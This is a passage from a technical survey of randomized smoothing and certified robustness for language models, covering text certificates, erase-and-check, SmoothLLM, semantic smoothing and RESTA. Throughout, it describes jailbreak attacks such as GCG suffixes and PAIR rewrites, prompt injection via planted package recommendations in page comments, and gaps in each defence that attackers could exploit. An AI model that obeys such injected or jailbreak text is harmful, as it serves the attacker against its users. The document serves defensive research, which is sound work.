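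Median smoothing gives a tighter bound than centre smoothing when the output is a single number. If the outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, an attack of size σ can move the median by at most 1. Centre smoothing limits the shift to 2.8 in theory and about 4.2 with the practical method. Text poses a further problem, because an important change may be very small by most distance measures, as when two instructions differ only in the name of the package to install.

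### Inputs with many dimensions

The formula for R does not contain d, the number of values in the input, but a fixed radius protects less against changes spread over many values. Changing every value by s moves the input a straight-line distance of s√d. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values, so a radius of 1 covers an equal change to all of them only if each value changes by less than 1/388, or about two thirds of one brightness level. For a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, the limit is more than four levels.

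Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that other kinds of noise don't solve this. They measured attacks by the ℓp norm, which is the straight-line distance when p = 2 and gives more weight to the largest single change as p increases. In the limit, the ℓ∞ norm is simply the largest change to any value. If the noise on each value is independent and follows the same symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ, the largest radius that can hold for all base models shrinks at least as fast as

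σ / d^(1/2 − 1/p) for p > 2

For the ℓ∞ norm, this is σ/√d. The proof uses a classifier that looks only at the sum of all the values. The noise added to different values partly cancels out, so its sum has a standard deviation of σ√d. An attacker who adds s to every value raises the sum by s·d, which is comparable to the noise when s is around σ/√d.

Normal noise achieves the same rate, so for p > 2 it is about as good as any noise of this type. Uniform noise, where each random amount is equally likely to lie anywhere between −b and b, is worse, because even its straight-line radius is below 2b/√d.

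In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) reach a similar result for any noise distribution. Certifying a fixed ℓ∞ radius for all base models requires the standard deviation of the noise to grow in proportion to √d for almost every pixel. They conclude that the noise will drown out the image as d grows.

This need not happen if the extra pixels mostly repeat what a coarser image already contained. Cohen and colleagues consider doubling an image's resolution in each direction and using a base model that first averages every block of four pixels. Averaging halves the noise, so σ can be twice as large without changing the answers, and the certified radius doubles. A brightness change across the whole image also doubles in size because there are four times as many pixels. The certificate therefore covers the same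 visible change as before, although the noise on each pixel has grown in proportion to √d.

For normal noise with a fixed σ, the upper limit on the straight-line radius R hardly depends on the dimension d when d is large, although some later work describes the radius as shrinking with d. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), for example, quotes a limit of 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a certain share of the noise. That ball has a radius of about σ√d, so the limit is about 5σ, which agrees with the result of Kumar and colleagues.

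All of these limits apply to certificates that use only the vote shares and must hold for every base model. A method that uses more information may do better. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds the noise after reducing the input to fewer dimensions. This removes features that hardly vary in the data but that an attacker could exploit, and enlarges the certified region.

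## Theorems for text, and how few words they cover

Gaussian noise can only be added to numbers, so it can't be applied directly to words. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and some researchers have added noise to these embeddings. The resulting certificates limit how far the embeddings may move. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues point out in *AdaptDel* (2025) that such certificates typically don't cover even one inserted, deleted or replaced word.

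Most smoothing methods for text therefore make random changes to whole words:

- Masking keeps a random selection of the words and puts a blank marker in place of every other word.
- Synonym substitution swaps random words for others with a similar meaning.
- Deletion removes random words and closes the gaps.

As in the Gaussian proof, the clean text and the attacked text produce overlapping sets of random copies, and the attacker can change votes only outside the overlap. With these methods, the overlap shrinks with each word the attacker changes.

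Synonym methods need a list of permitted replacements for every word, and their certificates cover only attackers who choose from that list. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, object that developers seldom know in advance what an attacker will change. This objection is decisive for prompt injection, because the attacker writes a new instruction into the page instead of replacing existing words with synonyms.

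### Six words in a hundred

Suppose a page has L words, each masked copy keeps k of them, and an attacker has replaced d words. If a copy blanks out all d replaced words, it is identical to a copy of the clean page, and the base model gives the same answer. There are C(L, k) ways to choose the words to keep, and C(L − d, k) of them avoid every replaced word. The share of copies in which at least one replaced word remains visible is therefore

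Δ = 1 − C(L − d, k) / C(L, k)

Let p_y be the share of clean copies that vote for the answer y, and let β be the share of votes for y among the copies that the attacker can influence. In the worst case y loses all of those votes, which make up βΔ of the total. It keeps its majority if

p_y − βΔ > 0.5

The value of β depends on which words the attacker picks, so the only choice that is always safe is β = 1.

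For example, take a page of 100 words, of which each copy keeps ten, and suppose that every copy votes for y.

| Replaced words | Δ | Votes that y is certain to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.27 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 58% |
| 6 | 0.48 | 52% |
| 7 | 0.53 | 47% |

Even if all the copies agree, the certificate covers at most six replaced words. If 90% agree, the limit is four. Using more copies can't raise the six-word limit, whereas for images each tenfold increase in copies raised the largest possible radius a little. The only way to raise the limit for text is to keep fewer words in each copy.

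| Words kept out of 100 | Most replaced words a certificate can cover |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0 |
| 30 | 1 |
| 20 | 3 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 2 | 29 |

A longer page raises the limit only if each copy keeps a smaller share of the words. If each copy keeps 100 of 1,000 words, the limit is still six. Keeping only ten raises it to 66, but the model then has to judge the page from ten scattered words.

Attack texts are usually longer than six words. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) describe automatically generated strings of 20 tokens as short in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, and these were enough to make chat models answer harmful requests. A comment that names a package and gives a reason to install it would also exceed six words. Covering 20 replaced words on a 100-word page would limit each copy to three words.

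A better proof would not raise these limits by much. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, study a version of masking that blanks each word independently with probability m. If p is the vote share before the attack, the share after d replacements is at least

p − (1 − mᵈ)

With m = 90%, the limit is again six words. Chen and colleagues prove that, as with Gaussian noise, no method that uses only the vote share can guarantee more. The worst-case base model gives as many of its right answers as it can on copies that show an original word the attacker replaced, because those copies cannot occur after the attack.

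They also show that replacing words with random ones from the vocabulary is at least as good as masking, and sometimes better. A random replacement can happen to restore the original word, so any randomised copy of the original text could also come from the attacked text. This advantage disappears as the vocabulary grows.

### A shortcut that weakens the proof

RanMASK, an earlier masking method, sets β to roughly p_y instead of 1, and Zhang and colleagues do the same. This assumes that copies showing a replaced word voted for y about as often as the other copies did. The smaller β produces larger radii, but the assumption fails when an attacker targets the words that matter most.

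Suppose 80% of the copies vote for y on the 100-word page. With β = 1, the certificate covers three words. With β = 0.8 it covers four, because Δ is 0.35 for four words and 0.80 − 0.8 × 0.35 is 0.52. Now suppose that every copy showing at least one of four particular words votes for y. An attacker who replaces these four can remove 35% of the votes, which leaves y with 45%, so the four-word certificate would be wrong. Sentiment in a short review often depends on a few such words, so radii calculated this way are estimates rather than guarantees.

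### Inserted words

Masking certificates use the Hamming distance, which compares two texts of equal length position by position. An attacker who posts a comment makes the page longer and shifts everything after the comment, so a Hamming certificate doesn't cover even a one-word comment.

Random deletion solves this problem. Suppose the procedure deletes each word independently with probability q, and the attacker has inserted d words. The procedure deletes all d of them with probability qᵈ, and what remains is then a random copy of the clean page. It follows that

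share of votes for y after d insertions ≥ qᵈ p_y

For d replaced words, the bound is p_y − (1 − qᵈ), the same as for independent masking. If q is 90% and every copy agrees, the limit is six insertions or six replacements. If 90% of the copies agree, the limit is five insertions or four replacements.

Covering a whole inserted comment of 50 words requires a deletion rate q of at least 98.7%, which leaves about four words of a 300-word page in each copy.

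Edit distance counts insertions, deletions and substitutions together, so a certificate based on it covers any mixture of the three up to the radius. Several of the AdaptDel researchers introduced deletion smoothing in 2023 with RS-Del, a method for detecting malware, and later applied it to text. These earlier versions deleted the same share of every input. A long review can lose a larger share of its words than a short one and remain understandable, so Huang and colleagues made AdaptDel's deletion rate depend on length. For a text of L words, AdaptDel deletes a share of 1 − k/L when that is above a minimum rate, which leaves about k words on average whatever the length.

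The short proof above no longer works in that case, because an insertion changes the length of the text, and with it the deletion rate, so a copy that has lost all the inserted words doesn't appear with the same probability as before. Huang and colleagues group the copies by how many words they have left and calculate how much more or less likely each group becomes. They then assume the least favourable base model and check every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions, one radius at a time, until the guarantee fails.

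The tests of AdaptDel covered four tasks and used RoBERTa, a small language model, as the base model. With a minimum deletion rate of 90%, the average certified radius was 0.99 words for star ratings of Yelp reviews, 2.86 for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, 5.65 for spotting unreliable news and 6.25 for spotting spam. These averages count wrong answers as a radius of zero. The emails in the spam collection average 228 words, so the average radius for spam is less than 3% of the average email's length.

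A variant called AdaptDel+ searches for the best deletion rate for each range of lengths. It raised the average radius for spam to 12.35 words, compared with 5.03 for a fixed rate. Huang and colleagues also report that their methods increase the median number of altered texts within the radius by up to 30 orders of magnitude. A gain of only about seven words is enough to produce an increase of that size, because each additional word in the radius multiplies the number of possible texts by millions.

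Each certificate required 5,000 copies, which AdaptDel processed in two to four seconds on one graphics processor. A large language model that took one second per copy would need 83 minutes. Huang and colleagues also accepted a 5% error rate, compared with 0.1% in the image tests. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on texts with missing words, which a developer who rents a model from another company may be unable to do.

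### Filling the gaps

Without fine-tuning, a model can do badly on text full of blanks. SelfDenoise, a method by Zhang and colleagues, masks random words in each copy of the text, then uses the same model to fill in the blanks and classify the result. When too many words are missing for the model to fill them in reliably, SelfDenoise removes the blanks instead. The completion step uses only the masked copy, so the certificate still holds, as it does with a denoiser for images.

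They tested SelfDenoise with Alpaca, an open model from 2023, on the sentiment of film reviews and the topics of news articles. At a radius of 5% of the words, its certified accuracy was higher than plain masking's by 11.5% for reviews and 26.3% for news. In a 20-word sentence, though, 5% is one word. Filling in the masked words also requires an extra call to the language model for each copy.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of those extra calls. A language model first reduces the text to a fixed number of its most important words. To make each copy, the software masks some of these words and fills the gaps with synonyms from WordNet, a database of related words, and from similar sources. It then groups the copies by meaning and takes a vote within the largest group. CluCERT processed 1,000 copies about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise.

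The table gives the average certified radius, in words, with GPT-3.5 as the base model.

| Method | Film reviews | News topics | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

These radii count words in the shortened text. If an attacker changes one word of the original article, the language model may select different words as important, which could change the shortened text in several places. A radius of 3.51 therefore doesn't guarantee that the prediction will stay the same if an attacker changes three words of the original. The method also estimates its equivalent of β from the vote share, so the problem with decisive words applies here too.

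The synonyms raise a more serious doubt. The proof assumes that a copy depends only on the words left visible. SelfDenoise meets this condition, but a copy filled with synonyms of the masked words also depends on those words. If an attacker changes "cheap" to "awful" and the software masks that position, the gap may contain "terrible" instead of "inexpensive". The attack has then influenced a copy that the proof counts as unaffected. If CluCERT looks up synonyms of the masked words, as Wang and colleagues describe, its radii don't follow from the theorem.

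Discarding copies can also increase the share of the vote that comes from copies showing a replaced word. If 27% of all copies show one, and the filter discards half of all copies but none of these, they make up 54% of the remaining vote. Wang and colleagues' proof doesn't allow for this, because it uses the same Δ with the filter as without it.

### Detectors for harmful prompts

The certificates above were mostly for sentiment and topic classification, but Chen and colleagues certify a detector of harmful prompts, which matters for jailbreaks. They smooth the detector by replacing random tokens, and the certificate guarantees that a harmful prompt's score stays above the detection threshold when an attacker changes a few tokens.

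On AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, a detector running on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. A token is often only part of a word, so this may be less than two words. When the attacker could change only tokens in a padded region that represents an added suffix, a detector running on Llama 3 8B had an average radius of 6.41 tokens. Padding lets the Hamming distance cover insertions, since adding a token becomes the same as replacing an empty one, but this requires knowing where the attacker will add text.

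Similar defences look much more robust when tested with actual attacks. Chen and colleagues built a strong automated attack that can add 20 tokens. It succeeded almost every time against four defences that don't use randomness, but models that used random masking or random replacement still refused 80% to 88% of the harmful requests. Chen and colleagues think these rates are too optimistic, because randomness makes it harder to find which changes help the attack. For 20-token attacks, the certificate therefore gives no guarantee, and the test result is only an upper limit on robustness.

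### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues obtained certificates for much longer additions by dropping the majority vote. Their procedure, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels a prompt as harmful or safe. An attacker may add nonsense to the end of a harmful request so that the filter labels it as safe. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. If the filter labels any version as harmful, the procedure rejects the prompt.

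If the attacker added at most d tokens, one of the versions is the original request. If the filter flags the original, the procedure rejects the attacked prompt, whatever tokens the attacker added. This guarantee needs no confidence bound because the procedure checks every version instead of a random sample. If the filter is random, the procedure flags the attacked prompt with at least the probability that the filter flags the original.

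This also makes the certified accuracy easy to measure without generating any attacks, because it is at least the share of ordinary harmful prompts that the filter recognises. Llama 2, prompted to act as the filter, recognised 92% of the 520 requests in AdvBench. DistilBERT, a small model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the purpose, recognised all 120 requests held back for testing. These rates apply to any value of d.

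The guarantee means that an attacker can't make a recognised harmful prompt look safe, but not that safe prompts will get through. Kumar and colleagues argue that nobody would want their own safe prompt rejected. This is reasonable for a chat model, but in a system of agents the attacker and the user are different people. Someone who can post a comment on the library's discussion page could include a sentence that the filter labels as harmful, and the web reader would then reject the whole page.

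Giving up protection in that direction makes the longer certificates possible, because erase-and-check needs only one of the shortened prompts to trigger the filter. A majority vote over the same prompts could certify a suffix of at most d/2 tokens, or ten if d is 20. It would usually certify far fewer, because a harmful request often looks harmless once enough of its ending is erased, and those versions would count as votes for "safe".

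The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For an input of n tokens,

suffix: d + 1

one block anywhere: nd − d(d − 1)/2 + 1

scattered tokens: Σ C(n, j), for j from 0 to d

The harmful requests in AdvBench have about 16 tokens on average, so adding 20 makes 36.

| Input and limit | Suffix | One block anywhere | Scattered tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 tokens, d = 6 | 7 | 202 | 2.4 million |
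| 36 tokens, d = 20 | 21 | 531 | 55 billion |
| 1,000 tokens, d = 20 | 21 | 19,811 | more than 10⁴¹ |

With DistilBERT, checking for one inserted block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt. Checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds, even though the safe prompts in this test averaged only about 14 tokens. The number of checks grows exponentially with the number of separate blocks the attacker can insert.

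More checks also mean more false alarms. If the filter wrongly labelled each version as harmful with an independent probability of 0.1%, the procedure would reject 2% of safe prompts with 21 checks and 41% with 531. Real errors are not independent, since the versions share most of their text, and the measured results were much better. With suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the procedure accepted 97% of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT. Kumar and colleagues had trained DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts and told Llama 2 to label incomplete requests as not harmful. For inserted blocks, Llama 2's accuracy fell faster as the limit rose, and the highest limit tested was 12 tokens. No test prompt was longer than 33 tokens, so the results don't show how many ordinary web pages the procedure would reject.

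Kumar and colleagues also tried faster versions of their method. One, which checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts, caught more than 90% of the attacked requests in less than 0.03 seconds each. It has no certificate, because it may skip the shortened prompt with exactly the attack text removed.

Erase-and-check covers only added text. If the attacker rewords the harmful request itself, none of the shortened versions is the original request. The procedure also depends on a filter that recognises the request in its plain form. A safety filter would normally accept the planted package recommendation, and erasing tokens from it doesn't make it look more dangerous.

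### Paraphrases and small changes of meaning

A paraphrase can change every word of a text without changing its meaning, which is far more change than any of these certificates cover. Huang and colleagues concede that edit distance is only a proxy for similarity of meaning. Synonym certificates come closer, but a paraphrase also changes the order and number of words. Grouping copies by meaning, as CluCERT does, may improve the vote but doesn't change what the certificate measures.

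Smoothing may still help against paraphrases that no proof covers. Huang and colleagues attacked their models with programs that replace important words with words of similar meaning. One such program reduced AdaptDel's accuracy on film reviews from 86.5% to 57.5%, and reduced the accuracy of a model that used adversarial training instead of smoothing from 94.0% to 6.0%. On spam, AdaptDel's accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 94.0%. These tests used 200 texts per task and limited each attack to 3,000 queries and two hours, so they support smoothing only as an empirical defence.

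The opposite mismatch also occurs, because a very small edit can reverse a text's meaning. A certificate with a radius of one word covers the insertion of "not". If someone rightly corrects a page's description of a package from "safe to install" to "not safe to install", the certified model is guaranteed to give the same answer as before. The problem is especially clear in the mathematics test, where replacing "three" with "five" in a word problem normally changes the correct result, but a certificate for one replaced word guarantees that the model's answer will stay the same. Certified accuracy doesn't reveal this, since it measures whether the answer to the original text is correct.

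### Free-form output

Two summaries of one page will almost never have identical wording, so a procedure can't count them as votes. The usual solution is to certify some property of the output. In the mathematics test, for instance, Wang and colleagues had the model return only the final number, which the software can count like any other label.

Chen and colleagues describe a more general method, in which a judge, which could be another model, reads the output for each random copy of the input and labels it safe or unsafe. If the share of safe outputs is guaranteed to stay above, say, 90% under any permitted attack, then an output for a random copy of the attacked input is safe with at least that probability. The judge can also test other properties, such as whether a piece of code is correct. But the certificate depends on the judge's accuracy, and it doesn't determine what the text says.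 Two summaries could both pass as safe and recommend different packages. Chen and colleagues expect useful certificates of this kind to be difficult in practice, and they concentrate on detectors instead.

They also consider certifying that a model doesn't begin its answer with "sure", because many automated jailbreaks are designed to elicit that word. This reduces the problem to a single token, but the certificate doesn't cover attacks designed to elicit a different opening.

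A smoothed model could decide by majority vote whether the coder should install a new package. But the coder would still write the command from the full text, including anything the attacker added, so a certificate for the decision wouldn't cover the command.

### How much text the task needs

Deleting more words increases the radius but leaves the base model less text to classify. Huang and colleagues measured this trade-off by raising AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate.

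| Task | Accuracy and radius at 50% | At 90% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp star ratings | 67.9%, 0.16 words | 57.0%, 0.99 words | 48.4%, 1.41 words |
| Film reviews | 94.6%, 0.34 words | 88.0%, 2.86 words | 85.3%, 4.26 words |
| Unreliable news | 99.3%, 0.53 words | 97.9%, 5.65 words | 96.2%, 9.64 words |
| Spam | 98.2%, 0.53 words | 97.7%, 6.25 words | 97.7%, 11.58 words |

How much accuracy is lost depends on the task. Spam is still recognisable from one word in 20, presumably because signs of it appear throughout the email. Choosing between three and four stars depends on details that most copies have lost. On Yelp reviews, increasing the radius by little more than one word reduced accuracy by almost 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning and filling the gaps help a model use the remaining words better, but they can't restore a deleted detail that was mentioned only once.

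This limits what smoothing can do about injected instructions in particular. Suppose a 300-word page contains a 12-word instruction, and the procedure deletes 90% of the page's words. An average copy contains about one word of the instruction, and only about one copy in 2,000 contains half of it or more. If the base model is a detector for injected instructions, nearly every copy will look harmless, and the smoothed detector may well certify the page as free of injections. Chen and colleagues' detectors are less affected, because in their tests the harmful request makes up most or all of the original prompt.

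If the base model instead decides whether the page calls for a new package, the developer wants the smoothed model to ignore a single line that an attacker wrote. But the library's own documentation may also mention a required package only once. Most copies will omit that line too, so the smoothed model will overlook a genuine requirement as reliably as a planted one.

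## Experiments with smoothing in single chat models

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applied smoothing to chat models by having a judge decide whether each answer amounts to a jailbreak and taking a vote on these verdicts. This defence and its successors greatly reduced the success of some known jailbreaks. These defences use only about ten copies of each prompt, and their guarantees are much weaker than the certificates for classifiers.

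### The SmoothLLM procedure

Robey and colleagues designed SmoothLLM with one attack in mind, called GCG. It appends a string of nonsense to a harmful request, and an automated search uses the model's internal calculations to find a string that makes the model comply. These strings are fragile. Changing a small share of their characters at random usually stops them from working. SmoothLLM takes advantage of this as follows:

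1. It makes N copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy, it picks q% of the characters at random and replaces each with a random letter, digit or symbol.
3. It sends every copy to the model and collects the N answers.
4. The judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not.
5. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, it returns one of these at random. Otherwise, it returns one of the other answers at random.

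Swapping replaces scattered characters. One variant replaces a block of consecutive characters, called a patch, and another inserts extra characters. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, since the procedure has no information about where an attack string begins or whether there is one.

For GCG, the judge was a list of phrases typical of refusals, such as apologies. Any answer without one of these phrases counted as a jailbreak, even a normal answer to a harmless question, so the vote was on whether the model refused. The judge also made mistakes when q was high, because the model sometimes replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, which counted as a successful attack.

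Without a defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two open models from 2023. With swaps and more than six copies, its success rate fell below 1% on both models. Two copies lowered it to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2 at q = 10%. A tie counts as a failed attack, so with two copies the attack has to work on both copies.

SmoothLLM did less well against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, for example as part of a story, until the target complies. With ten copies and q = 5%, PAIR's success rate fell from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. A few typing errors leave the request readable, so it keeps most of its persuasive effect. The same applies to prompt injection. A model can still follow a plausible posted comment that recommends a package, even when one character in 20 is wrong.

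On GPT-3.5, the same settings reduced PAIR's success rate from 76% to 12%, a factor of about six. Elsewhere, Robey and colleagues report a factor of 29 for this model, but that was the best result from many combinations of N and q. A developer can't pick the best combination without knowing the attack in advance.

A perplexity filter defends against GCG about as well as SmoothLLM and takes much less compute. It rejects prompts to which a language model assigns very low probability, such as strings of nonsense. Across four models, GCG succeeded 0.5% of the time on average against the filter and 0.75% against SmoothLLM. SmoothLLM did better against PAIR, which succeeded 21% of the time on average, compared with 36% against the filter.

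### The cost to ordinary answers

The user receives an answer to a damaged copy of the prompt, so ordinary answers get worse. With patches, q = 5% and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. With swaps, which protected best against GCG, it fell to 64.3%. PIQA questions have two options, so guessing gets 50% right, and swaps removed almost half of the model's advantage over guessing.

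On OpenBookQA, a science test with four options per question, Llama 2's score fell from 33.8% to 24.8% when the defence used swaps, which is no better than guessing. Robey and colleagues nevertheless describe the scores with and without the defence as particularly close on this test.

Exact names are a particular problem for agents. At q = 5%, a 12-character package name survives intact in about 54% of copies. A model can often correct a misspelt word, but it may not recognise a misspelt package name, which could also be the name of a different package.

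Robey and colleagues also tried a version that sometimes returns the model's answer to the original prompt, presumably only if the model refused none of the copies. They write that it does so when the result of the vote is "no jailbreak", but this can't be right. Under a GCG attack most copies lead to refusals, so that would be the result and the model would answer the intact attack, yet they report GCG success rates of at most 2%. This version followed instructions as well as the undefended model.

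SmoothLLM queries the model N times for every prompt. Robey and colleagues point out that GCG needs about 256,000 queries to find one attack string, while the defence needs at most 20 or so per prompt. But the attacker can reuse the string, whereas the defender has to run the extra queries for every prompt from every user. Strings found on Vicuna also worked on GPT-3.5 in 28.7% of cases.

### A guarantee that depends on the attack

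Robey and colleagues prove a guarantee for SmoothLLM that assumes the attack string is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the string's characters are changed and succeeds if fewer are.

Suppose the prompt has m characters, s of which belong to the attack string, and each copy has M changed characters. Ignoring the 1% chance that a random replacement is the same as the original character, the probability that the attack fails on one copy is

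α = Σ C(s, i) C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M), for i from k to the smaller of M and s

This is the probability that at least k of the M changes fall within the attack string. The attack fails overall if it fails on at least half of the copies, which has the probability

P = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

The published formula mistakenly has C(M, i) in place of C(s, i). For a four-character prompt with a two-character attack string and one changed character, it gives a 25% chance that the change falls in the attack string, instead of the correct 50%.

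If a 240-character prompt contains a 100-character attack string, then with q = 10% and ten copies, each copy has 24 changed characters, of which an average of ten fall within the attack string.

| k | Attack fails on one copy | Attack fails overall |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97.8% | more than 99.99% |
| 8 | 86.3% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 58.2% | 80% |
| 12 | 25.5% | 8% |

The result depends almost entirely on k, which is determined by the attacker's string and the model. If an attacker finds a string that still works after 11 changes instead of five, the probability of stopping it falls from almost 100% to 8%. The SmoothLLM guarantee covers only strings that are fragile enough, and the defender cannot ensure that an attacker will use one, whereas a masking certificate holds whichever words the attacker chooses.

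Ten copies, which would certify almost nothing for a classifier, are enough here only because the theorem takes α as known.

### When attacks fade instead of failing

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attack strings really are k-unstable. They generated GCG and PAIR attacks for 500 harmful requests and measured how often these still worked on Llama 2 and Vicuna after i characters had changed. The success rate did not drop to zero at any particular point. It declined along a curve of the form

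success rate ≈ a e^(−bi) + c

For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, a was 0.292, b was 0.376 and c, the success rate that remains however many characters change, was 0.013. PAIR's success rate generally declined more slowly and had a higher c, because its attacks depend on meaning rather than exact characters.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra describe the original assumption as overly conservative. It is in fact too optimistic, because it rules out attacks that survive many changes. They replace it with a weaker assumption. A string is (k, ε)-unstable if the attack succeeds with a probability of at most ε once at least k of its characters have changed. The probability that the attack fails on one copy then has the lower bound

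α ≥ (1 − ε) Σ C(s, i) C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M), for i from k to the smaller of M and s

The bound is calculated as if the attack succeeds on every copy with fewer than k changes in the attack string, although many attacks would fail on those copies too. When ε = 0, the bound reduces to the original formula for α.

In the paper's worked example, a company wants to block at least 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2, and accepts ε = 0.05. According to the fitted curve, the attack's success rate falls below 5% after six changes, so k is 6. For the same 240-character prompt, at least six changes fall within the attack string 97.8% of the time, so α is at least 0.95 × 97.8%, or 92.9%. SmoothLLM then has at least a 99.998% chance of stopping the attack with ten copies, and 99.5% with two.

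Raising ε while keeping everything else the same shows how much depends on it.

| ε | Attack fails on one copy, at least | Attack fails overall, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92.9% | 99.998% |
| 0.2 | 78.2% | 99.0% |
| 0.3 | 68.5% | 94% |
| 0.4 | 58.7% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 48.9% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 39.1% | 34% |

With voting, a moderate ε has little effect on the guarantee, but the guarantee falls sharply as α approaches 50%. When α is below 50%, adding copies weakens the guarantee further. At ε = 0.5, the guaranteed probability falls from 60% with ten copies to about 45% with 100 and 25% with 1,000, because a larger vote reflects the majority more reliably and the majority may now favour the attacker.

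The type of random change also matters. For patches on the same model, the fitted constants are 0.165, 0.112 and 0.043, so the success rate falls below 5% only after 28 changes. SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in this example, so it can't reach ε = 0.05 with patches.

The measured ε is also an average over many attack strings, but the theorem requires the value for a particular string. Suppose 5% of strings survive any number of changes and the other 95% always fail. The average success rate is 5%, but voting doesn't help against the strings that survive, so SmoothLLM stops 95% of attacks instead of 99.998%. An attacker who can test strings in advance would then use only the ones that survive.

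Kumarappan and Mehrotra explicitly assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the random copies. They measured the curves on models with seven billion parameters, using known attacks that nobody had designed to withstand random changes. They advise developers to refit the curve for each model and attack. Refitting makes the guarantee more accurate for attacks the developer already has, but ε for a new attack is unknown until someone measures it.

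### Rewriting the prompt

Random characters damage harmless prompts as well as attacks. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou et al., 2024) therefore uses changes meant to keep the meaning. The model itself rewrites each copy in one of seven ways: it corrects the spelling, puts the verbs in the past tense, substitutes synonyms, translates, summarises, paraphrases or reformats the text. The other steps are the same as in SmoothLLM, with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

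Different rewrites suit different prompts. Correcting the spelling breaks up a GCG string but does nothing to a well-written PAIR prompt, whereas a summary may drop the fictional story that made the request seem acceptable. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose the rewrites for each prompt. The network learned to pick summaries and reformatting for attacks, and only light corrections for harmless prompts.

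On Vicuna, ready-made PAIR attacks succeeded 20% of the time against this defence, compared with 46% against SmoothLLM with swaps. The defence lowered Vicuna's score for following instructions from 46.8% to 44.2%, while SmoothLLM lowered it to 18.7%. The network had trained on other examples of PAIR and GCG attacks, but not on attacks from AutoDAN, a program that refines handwritten jailbreaks. AutoDAN attacks succeeded 26% of the time.

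A much simpler defence, in which Vicuna checked its own answers for harmful content, came close to these attack success rates. PAIR and AutoDAN attacks each succeeded 30% of the time. However, Vicuna's instruction-following score fell to 28.7% because it rejected too many harmless answers.

Rewriting can also preserve an attack. When Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 prompts containing GCG strings, it turned most of the apparent nonsense into readable instructions, such as a request for a particular tone or for the answer as computer code. The strings evidently had a meaning for the model. The paraphrase removed the string or left nothing that fitted a common jailbreak strategy in only 17 cases.

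Semantic smoothing has no certificate because nobody can calculate how often rewriting an attacked prompt would produce the same text as rewriting the original prompt. The attacker's text may also influence how the model rewrites the prompt.

### Adding noise to embeddings

Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, returned to adding random noise to numbers. Their method, RESTA, leaves the text as it is and adds noise to the embeddings of the user's tokens. It also needs no judge, because it votes on one token at a time:

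1. It makes ten noisy versions of the embedded prompt.
2. The model proposes the next token for each version.
3. The most common proposal becomes the next token of the answer, and RESTA adds it to all ten versions.
4. After 20 tokens, the voting stops. The model completes the answer alone, using the original prompt and the 20 tokens chosen so far.

A model that begins with a refusal usually continues to refuse, so Hase and colleagues apply smoothing only to the first 20 tokens of the answer, which saves a great deal of computation. The model then generates the rest of the answer from the prompt without any noise, so an attack designed to produce a harmless opening followed by harmful content might get past this defence.

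The table lists the Vicuna results from both groups of researchers. The groups used different attack prompts and judges, as the two SmoothLLM rows show, so each defence is best compared with SmoothLLM in the same group's tests.

| Test | Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | None | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |
| | SmoothLLM, swaps | 0% | 46% | 18.7% |
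| | Semantic smoothing | 2% | 20% | 44.2% |
| Hase and colleagues | None | 94% | 84.1% | 47% |
| | SmoothLLM, swaps | 7% | 65.8% | 24% |
| | RESTA, strong noise | 2% | 30.4% | 27.5% |

With weaker noise, RESTA kept the instruction-following score at 44.4%, but PAIR succeeded half the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SmoothLLM, because Hase and colleagues ran it with q = 10%, while Robey and colleagues consider the loss of quality manageable only up to q = 5%. Hase and colleagues also chose the type and strength of noise separately for different attacks. For one attack on Llama 2, they used noise at right angles to each embedding, while the results in the table come from noise that changes each embedding's length but not its direction.

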